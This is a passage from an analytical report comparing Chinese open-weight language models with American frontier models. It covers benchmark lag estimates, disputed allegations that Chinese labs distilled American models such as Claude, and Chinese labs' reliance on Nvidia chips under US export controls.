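This method tends to give longer lags than simpler ones because it counts every gap that a new model closes, including old ones. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, contributed one gap of about ten months, although the model as a whole was less far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's overall score and looks back to the first closed model that matched it. By that count, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024 because it matched GPT-4o, though it is also correct to say that it was 16 months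 behind the original GPT-4.

Epoch AI's figures have the same ambiguity. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were an average of three months and 7 ECI points behind the best models, and its figures for early 2026 were four months and 8 points. Kimi K2.6's score of 152 falls between those of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153), which was five months older, so either five or eight months is a fair estimate of its lag. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 is about 11 points wide, so the increase from three months to four may mean very little.

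All of these measures give the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched. The time the Chinese lab will need to reach today's American level can be quite different. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An open lab that was 8 points behind and improved at the same pace would also need about eight and a half months, even though the average lag was four months.

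In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis report from August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a single trend. Labs improve on a benchmark until it is so easy that it no longer separates their models, and then everyone moves to a new one. The report therefore splits the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves, then measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era.

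| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 20 months, counting from ChatGPT's launch |
| Reasoning | o1-preview (September 2024) | R1's May 2025 update | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |

The catch-up time roughly halves with each era, a pattern Cloutier and colleagues call remarkably consistent. But three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the last one depends on which model marks the start of the era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. Cloutier and colleagues started with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, a model that can carry out long tasks by itself.

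The second row also conflicts with the 4.3 months from the threshold method, although both start from o1-preview. The original R1 crossed several of the same thresholds as o1-preview but scored 12 points lower on SemiAnalysis' combined score. DeepSeek closed that gap only with its May update.

### DeepSeek V4: two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026, and estimates of how far it trailed American models differ by a factor of four. The lowest comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. V4 Pro, the larger version, matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released 2.2 months earlier.

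DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the model matches the best closed models on many reasoning tests but trails Gemini 3.1 Pro on general knowledge. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted, DeepSeek said V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of their successors, and concluded that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with others that put the American lead at seven months, and found no evidence that the gap was shrinking.

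The highest estimate, about eight months, comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested V4 Pro and put it level with GPT-5. CAISI noted that V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose.

CAISI assumed that each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two. It fitted this to all the results to give each model one score, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

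The individual results (in %) show where the gap comes from:

| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition maths) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
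| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 did well on the first three tests, which are public and well known. It did worse on PortBench and the set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used, which are not public. Part of the gap is probably because labs train on public tests, or at least on very similar tasks, which raises their models' scores more than their general ability. But V4 also did worse on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so it may also be worse at hacking and other long tasks than at answering exam questions.

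CAISI's weighting is a better reason for caution about its evaluation than its government ties. It gave five subject areas equal weight but used only one test in each of two areas, hacking and abstract reasoning, and V4 did badly on both. CAISI does belong to a government that wants American AI to look strong. When it published an earlier evaluation, the Secretary of Commerce announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

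The next evaluation shows how much such choices matter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. V4's gap was eight months, but GLM-5.2 did only somewhat better than V4 at hacking and scored about the same on nearly every other test they shared. It was slightly worse on PortBench (42% to 44%). The new evaluation also left out abstract reasoning, one of V4's weak subjects. Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Opus 4.7 was only two months old.

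### What the scores leave out

Even a private test covers only a sample of the work people want done. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' combined score, but Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model but mostly to the limits of benchmarks. If a lab trains a model on practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, the model's score will rise faster than its usefulness. They also wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, which is an exaggeration but fits the idea that R1's scores overstated its usefulness.

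Lambert (2026) advocates open models, which makes his view that people overstate their progress more credible. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, he estimated in February that the gap was about six months and saw no sign that it was closing. He argued that combined scores can hide a very large difference on one test, and that the leading American labs have a better sense of which abilities matter. He expected open models to stay 6 to 9 months behind, but was surprised that they had kept so close to labs with vastly more resources.

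The leading labs also have better models than the ones they have released. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and allow that Anthropic may have finished its Mythos model 114 days before releasing Fable 5. OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but didn't release o3 until April. So R1 was close to the best reasoning model people could use, but further from the best one OpenAI had built. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, so comparing releases is misleading only to the extent that American labs wait longer to release theirs.

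### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models' public scores trailed American ones by only 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews (2026) reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. This percentage can't be converted into months, because when the leaders are near the top of a test, followers can close most of the gap in scores while staying just as far behind in time.

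Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Within days, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". His newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a new model. SemiAnalysis' result is consistent with his estimate, since Fable 5 was only about five weeks old.

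Other assessments of K3 were less favourable. By Raschka's method, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Counting from K3's first release would make the lag about 84 days, since Moonshot had planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and guessed six. He noted that K3's scores all came from its highest effort setting, which usually meant using far more tokens than its American rivals did in similar tests.

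K3's weakest known area is hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests run jointly by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI. In the first, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In the second, a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Still, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and GLM-5.2, only a month older, had averaged 11 steps. These results are preliminary and cover only hacking, so they don't show how far behind K3 is overall.

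By September the estimates had settled at around four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model five ECI points behind on 1 September. It also found a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, an organisation that measures AI progress by how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can finish. The length of the tasks closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given time they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can.

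The newest figures are from 3 December and concern Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, the shortest lag among the flagship models he lists. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when a new model comes out, so it looks shortest when measured on a release day.

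Measuring the lag in time also doesn't show how far ahead the leader had moved. Mowshowitz had made the same point about K3, writing that "the months are denser now". K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368. That 31-point gap is more than twice what Anthropic had gained in the 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. K3.1 Pro was three months behind by the calendar, but about six months behind at Anthropic's earlier pace, if points mean the same at every level.

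American open-weight models were further back. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months more than K3.1 Pro.

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, had studied a chart of the closing gap and predicted in *Prediction* that an open model at the frontier would come out on that same date, 3 December 2026. The best open model that day was 93 days behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That warning is about the future lag, so it doesn't contradict Raschka's figure.

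### Was R1's near-parity a passing moment?

In January 2025, Amodei called the early, cheap period of reinforcement learning a "crossover point", at which several companies could make good reasoning models, and predicted that it would end quickly. If he was right, the gap between American and Chinese models should have widened after R1.

For the rest of 2025, most of the evidence supports him. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1. On WeirdML, one of its private tests, made up of unusual machine-learning problems, no open model had caught up with o1-preview after 11 months. DeepSeek's May update of R1 scored 140 on the ECI in Epoch AI's October data, slightly below the 141 of OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. About a week after the update, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored 146.

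CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, from September 2025, also found its models behind the best American ones. CAISI tested R1, its May update and the newer V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model in the evaluation. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%, but on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro they were within a point of each other. CAISI also gave R1 25% on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek had reported 49%, level with o1. CAISI's set-up tends to give lower scores on this test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but R1 was probably never as close to o1 at practical software work as DeepSeek's figures suggested.

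The evidence from 2026 is worse for the prediction. By Raschka's measure, the lag at release was 130 days for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That would mean the gap was wide even when R1 came out. The largest fall is in yaroslavvb's data, from 9.8 months for V3 to 3.4 for GLM-5.2, but the 9.8-month figure is doubtful. It comes from matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus on an index built around much harder, newer tests, where old models all score low and their order is unreliable. Epoch AI's scale puts V3 well above Claude 3 Opus, 132 to 127.

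Amodei was probably right that R1 came out at an unusually favorable time for a follower. He was wrong about how many companies could keep making good reasoning models, since DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba were all doing so in 2026. The gap also did not keep widening, at least on public tests. R1 had been about four months behind on those tests, and the best Chinese model in December 2026 was about three months behind. No comparable series of private test results runs past the summer, and the last results showed Chinese models six months or more behind.

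## How much do Chinese labs depend on American models?

Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones since R1, but the American labs kept working throughout, and some of their work helped the Chinese labs. Apart from chips, a Chinese lab can get American help in three ways. It can train its models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. It can use published American research. Or it can learn from an American release that an approach works, and decide to fund it. American companies and officials mostly talk about distillation. There is good evidence that Chinese labs do a lot of it, but much less evidence that they need it.

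### What distillation can pass on

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google, who named distillation in 2015, used the term more narrowly, for training a small model to match the probabilities that a large one assigned to every possible answer. Customers of Claude or GPT don't see all these probabilities, so a Chinese lab instead collects written answers from the stronger model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) to predict them word by word.

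Suppose the student has to multiply 17 by 24. If it answers straight away, it is right 10% of the time. If it writes out three steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408), it gets each step right 90% of the time, and so the whole answer right 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. At first it writes out the steps in only 5% of its attempts, so its overall chance of success is

0.05 × 73% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 13%

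The lab then trains it on thousands of the teacher's worked answers, and it starts to write out the steps 95% of the time. Its chance of success rises to

0.95 × 73% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 70%

although its arithmetic is no better than before. On a problem with 20 steps, where answering straight away never works, the same student succeeds only 0.95 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. A teacher that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 82% of its attempts.

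The student in this example has learned the teacher's method but not its reliability. It has to gain reliability through reinforcement learning, which distillation makes more productive. R1-Zero learned nothing from a question if all 16 of its attempts failed. Distillation would raise the student's chance of solving the 20-step problem at least once in 16 tries from about 9% to about 86%. In real models, method and reliability are less separate, because a student that sees enough worked answers also gets somewhat better at the individual steps.

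Experiments in training real models on another model's answers have given very different results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2024), researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on ChatGPT's answers. Increasing the training data from 25 million to 150 million tokens did essentially nothing to improve its scores in knowledge, programming and maths, though it picked up ChatGPT's style. DeepSeek had much more success when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1. That model reached 73% on the AIME maths competition, against 47% when DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model with reinforcement learning instead. The main reason for the difference is probably that R1's answers included all of its reasoning, while ChatGPT's were ordinary chat replies.

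This makes a model's written reasoning the most useful thing for a competitor to collect. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start. Google showed Gemini's at first and then hid it. Nathan Lambert suggested in his newsletter Interconnects that Google probably did this for fear of distillation (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, February 2026).

Even with the teacher model's full reasoning, the student still needs a strong base model. In reinforcement learning, it also has to learn from its own attempts, because the training adjusts how likely it is to repeat them. A teacher can write the questions or grade the answers, but the lab has to generate the attempts on its own chips, which Lambert notes takes most of the computing power.

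### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI began raising concerns about DeepSeek privately soon after R1 came out. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the memo, according to The News.

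Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. DeepSeek's requests mostly involved reasoning and grading other answers, and some were for politically safe replies to sensitive questions. Moonshot and MiniMax focused more on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

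In June Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of distillation. It told two senators in a letter that they had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with its models between 22 April and 5 June (The Standard, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately comment. Anthropic wanted the government's help because, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out, export controls don't cover distillation.

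The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger:

| Lab | February count | Later count | Period of later count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May–July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
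| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the results for training. Z.ai used Claude to grade answers and clean up data. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure. This is a different kind of dependence, because a lab that uses Claude for programming works faster whether or not it trains models on Claude's text. If it lost access, it would have to use its own models for this work.

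The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development rather than a supplement to it. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak support, because a lab can distill on a large scale when doing so is cheap and useful but not essential.

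Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, came out after R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, after the alleged distillation period had ended. These models could have helped train later versions of V3 and R1, but not the original releases that made DeepSeek famous.

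China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry instead called distillation a neutral practice that American companies use too, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times. Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports this. He said that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

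OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese labs they accuse, and Anthropic also has a reason to make distillation sound important because it supports export controls. In February it argued that much of China's rapid progress came from American models, and that people had wrongly taken this progress as evidence that the controls don't work. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, so its counts are more believable than its claims about distillation's effect, but outsiders can't check how it decided which lab was behind each account. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that Google and xAI have made similar accusations. Even researchers who think distillation matters little agree that it happens.

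### Did R1 copy OpenAI?

Mahmood also told the committee that DeepSeek created R1 through the first widely publicised distillation attack. DeepSeek has denied this. Its researchers told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported in September 2025. The researchers acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI models.

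R1-Zero is the best evidence for DeepSeek's side, because it nearly matched R1 at maths without any worked examples to copy. So even if some of OpenAI's outputs had entered R1's later training, they could explain little of its maths ability. V3 could have learned some patterns of reasoning from the web, but probably not from o1, which was only a few months old and whose full reasoning OpenAI had never shown.

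All of this relies on DeepSeek's description of its own training. But other groups have repeated the basic experiment. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Nature that those groups' results made copying from OpenAI look unnecessary. He couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had copied anyway.

V3's dependence on American models is harder to judge. It is a general chat model, and ChatGPT's answers were all over the web by 2024, so they probably influenced its style and perhaps its knowledge. But the same is true of any model trained on web text collected that year, including American ones.

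### How much difference does it make now?

Based on Anthropic's first numbers, Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that DeepSeek had collected about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion between them. Olmo 3, an open American model, had about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. He therefore thought Moonshot's and MiniMax's collections were large enough to improve a model meaningfully, if the labs could work out how to use them.

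"Negligible" may be too strong, since R1 needed only 800,000 examples and 150,000 well-chosen ones could have been quite useful. A better reason to expect little effect is that DeepSeek seems to have used its requests for several small experiments.

But by Lambert's assumption, the 12.1 million exchanges counted in July would be 120 to 300 billion tokens in two weeks. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 12 billion, more than half of what Olmo 3 used. This weakens an argument that Bahrad Sokhansanj had made that month in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). He pointed out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax and yet made some of China's best models, which suggested that distillation wasn't crucial. That argument no longer works for whatever DeepSeek releases next. It is still reasonable for V4, which DeepSeek released in April, before the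 July traffic, unless DeepSeek had collected much more data that Anthropic missed or had taken it from other American models.

After Kimi K3 came out, Lambert returned to the subject in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, where he describes distillation as a way to get a model started in a new area. His example is a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect answers from a frontier model and train on them as a starting point. After that comes a long process of generating and filtering more data and then reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of a model's final ability than it used to. He therefore thinks distillation is "becoming less impactful".

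He also disagrees with the US agencies about K3. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because it came out only about five weeks before K3. Anthropic's September report gives him some support. It mentions only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class or higher, and the lab it describes trying to use Fable is Z.ai, which gave up.

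Beren Millidge, a researcher at the American start-up Zyphra, goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He doesn't think losing access to American models would severely hamper Chinese labs, because they could replace what they take. American labs pay companies such as Scale and Surge billions of dollars for human experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. He suspects Chinese labs prefer American models because people are slow and expensive. A lab could also have its own model attempt each problem many times, keep the correct solutions and train on those, though this would take more computing. In his experience, the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on, and distilled answers do little to help with that.

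Chinese models can also replace American ones as teachers. The strongest model isn't always the best one to learn from. OpenThoughts 3, an open collection of reasoning examples, got better results with Alibaba's small QwQ-32B than with the stronger R1. Kimi and GLM are freely available, so a lab that lost Claude would still have good teachers, though not for the abilities that only Claude has.

The effect would probably differ between companies. In June 2026 Interconnected, a newsletter about Chinese technology companies, predicted that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback for some labs. Independent labs would suffer most, because companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have large amounts of data from their own products. Moonshot, which made the best Chinese model of December 2026, is an independent lab.

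Lambert and Millidge both work on open models and use other models' outputs themselves, so they have reasons to dislike a crackdown. Still, R1-Zero supports their main argument, that reinforcement learning can produce much of a model's ability without a teacher model. The strongest evidence against them is Anthropic's claim that, in its own research, distillation could bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these labs had collected. Anthropic gave no figures. It also didn't say whether the student model could have gained as much from a Chinese teacher, which matters more for what would happen without American models.

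A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from if a lab trains it further with reinforcement learning. Lambert's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he believes learned a lot from Anthropic's larger Opus models and which was for a time better than any Opus model Anthropic had released. American officials sometimes claim otherwise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", ABC News reported. That would be true if Chinese labs only trained their models to imitate American ones.

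### Published research, and borrowing in the other direction

DeepSeek's work draws heavily on American research. Google researchers invented the transformer, the basic design of nearly all language models, and developed mixture of experts for language models. OpenAI published proximal policy optimization, the method that GRPO simplifies. A team at Meta published multi-token prediction in April 2024, and DeepSeek adapted it for V3, released eight months later.

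If American labs stopped building, Chinese labs would keep what they have learned from these papers and lose only future ones. The leading American labs had already become much more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its hardware and its training method. Much of what Americans still publish comes from universities and from companies that are not at the frontier, and that research could continue even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped building.

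DeepSeek has published a lot of work that Americans use, and anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic can read how it trained R1. American firms also build directly on Chinese models. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service assistant.

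This borrowing is legal because the Chinese companies publish their models under licences that allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their outputs to train competing models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes the odd result that a Western lab is not allowed to train on the outputs of GPT or Claude, but can build on a Chinese model that allegedly did. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in these rules, but it also accepts that distillation explains only part of China's lead in open models.

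American firms' use of Chinese models doesn't show that American frontier labs depend on those models. Airbnb wants a cheap model that is good enough, whereas Moonshot, a Chinese lab, wants to learn from a model better than its own. If Chinese labs stopped building models, Airbnb would have to pay more or use a weaker open model, but the best models would probably keep improving at about the same rate.

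### o1 and the demonstration effect

OpenAI's o1 is the best recent case for judging how much a follower gains from seeing that an approach works. OpenAI previewed it on 12 September 2024 with a graph that showed its maths scores rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing for reinforcement learning, and as the model worked longer on each question. OpenAI published neither the method nor the model's full reasoning, but competitors learned that the approach worked and roughly how much scores improved with additional computing.

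The ideas predated o1. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own solutions, keeping only the ones that reached the right answer. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper about a small maths model. GRPO raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 47% to 52%. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the training made the model more likely to choose correct answers it could already find, rather than improving its fundamental ability.

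Other reasoning models came soon after OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek previewed an early version of R1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview, and Alibaba previewed QwQ eight days later. Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Three Chinese companies had thus produced reasoning models within 130 days of o1-preview. By then, as Amodei noted, companies were preparing to spend far more on this kind of training.

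Without o1, so many companies would probably not have done this at the same time. In its first paper on R1, DeepSeek credited o1 as the first model to improve by reasoning at greater length. But 69 days is very little time to start from nothing. DeepSeek already had the training method and people who knew how to use it, so o1 probably just gave it a reason to try the method on a much larger scale. That trial, R1-Zero, took only 101,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 512 chips.

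o1 didn't give competitors the recipe. Many researchers guessed that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or had used a search method like the one in Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither had worked well for it. The simple method that did work was one it had to find for itself, or at least to pick out from several that looked promising.

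Without o1, I would guess that Chinese labs would have taken months longer to build a reasoning model, rather than years. DeepSeek had GRPO for seven months and did nothing comparable with it until OpenAI showed what was possible, which could suggest a longer delay. But for most of that time DeepSeek also lacked a base model strong enough for the method to work well. Once V3 existed, someone at DeepSeek would probably have tried GRPO on it, since the experiment cost so little, and the scores would have risen whether or not OpenAI had released anything. A company might wait much longer to pursue a capability that takes a billion-dollar training run to discover if nobody had shown that it would work.

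### What would show whether they could manage alone

The most direct test would be to train three copies of one open base model, the first on Claude's answers, the second on Kimi's, and the third on its own filtered attempts, and then give all three the same reinforcement learning. Comparing the first copy with the third would show how much a good teacher helps, and comparing the first with the second would show how much it helps that the teacher is American, which is what matters if American labs stop building. Sokhansanj proposed that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, study how much distillation contributes, and it seems well able to run this experiment. The results would depend on the subject, so the experiment would need to cover long programming tasks as well as maths.

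Anthropic's new safeguards provide an imperfect test of this dependence. The company reported in October that they had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If Chinese labs depend heavily on Claude, their progress should slow, especially in coding and tool use, where they had been collecting data. Their maths should suffer less, since a computer can check the answers and models can practise without another model's outputs. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon to show whether this is happening, because Moonshot could have trained it on data collected before the safeguards. Models from the first half of 2027 should be more informative, although the labs might switch to GPT or Gemini, and a chip shortage could also slow them down.

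Another sign of independence would be a Chinese model doing something important that no American model could yet do, since a lab can't distil an ability from a teacher that lacks it. K3's narrow win over Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' combined score is weak evidence of this, because both models were doing the same kinds of tasks. R1-Zero comes closer. OpenAI had got there first with o1, but DeepSeek had to work out the method for itself and was the first to publish one that others could repeat.

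## How much do Chinese labs depend on American chips?

In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot still seemed to reserve Nvidia's chips for their most important training runs. Chinese chips, mostly Huawei's, handle a growing share of user queries, but Huawei can't make nearly enough. Replacing Nvidia's chips would be much harder for a Chinese lab than replacing Claude's outputs as training data.

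### The chips behind V3 and R1

The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 were a small part of DeepSeek's reported fleet of about 50,000 Nvidia chips. According to SemiAnalysis, the fleet was a mix of three kinds:

| Chip | How it performs | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | The full version | No |
| H800 | Calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly | Until October 2023 |
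| H20 | Much weaker for training, but good at generating text | Yes, except for about three months in 2025 |

Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher, told a House committee that Nvidia had developed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 controls. The controls restricted chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing power and a threshold for the speed of data exchange, so Nvidia could comply by reducing only the speed of data exchange.

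Amodei thought DeepSeek had probably received its H800s before the ban. He argued that any H100s must have been smuggled, and he thought it very likely that some of DeepSeek's chips were. Nvidia stated that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". That could be true of V3 and R1 even if DeepSeek also owned smuggled H100s, provided it trained both models on H800s as it reported. Outsiders don't know how many H100s DeepSeek had. Amodei said in interviews that it had 50,000, but later corrected this to a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s.

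The figure of 50,000 has also become harder to believe. In minutes of an investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng supposedly said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Most had arrived in the previous two months, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 that spring. Part of the difference could be H20s, which count for little in such a conversion, or chips that belonged to High-Flyer.

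DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg could not verify a transcript of the meeting. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company suspended its fundraising partly because online reports of what Liang had told investors frustrated him. The leak was therefore probably at least partly genuine, though this doesn't confirm any particular number.

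The smuggling claims continued in early 2026, when an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American export controls bar from China. Reuters could not find out where the official got this information.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

American policy has tightened overall, but with two large reversals:

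- October 2022: The first controls take effect, covering chips such as the H100.
- October 2023: An update bans the H800. Nvidia can still sell the H20.
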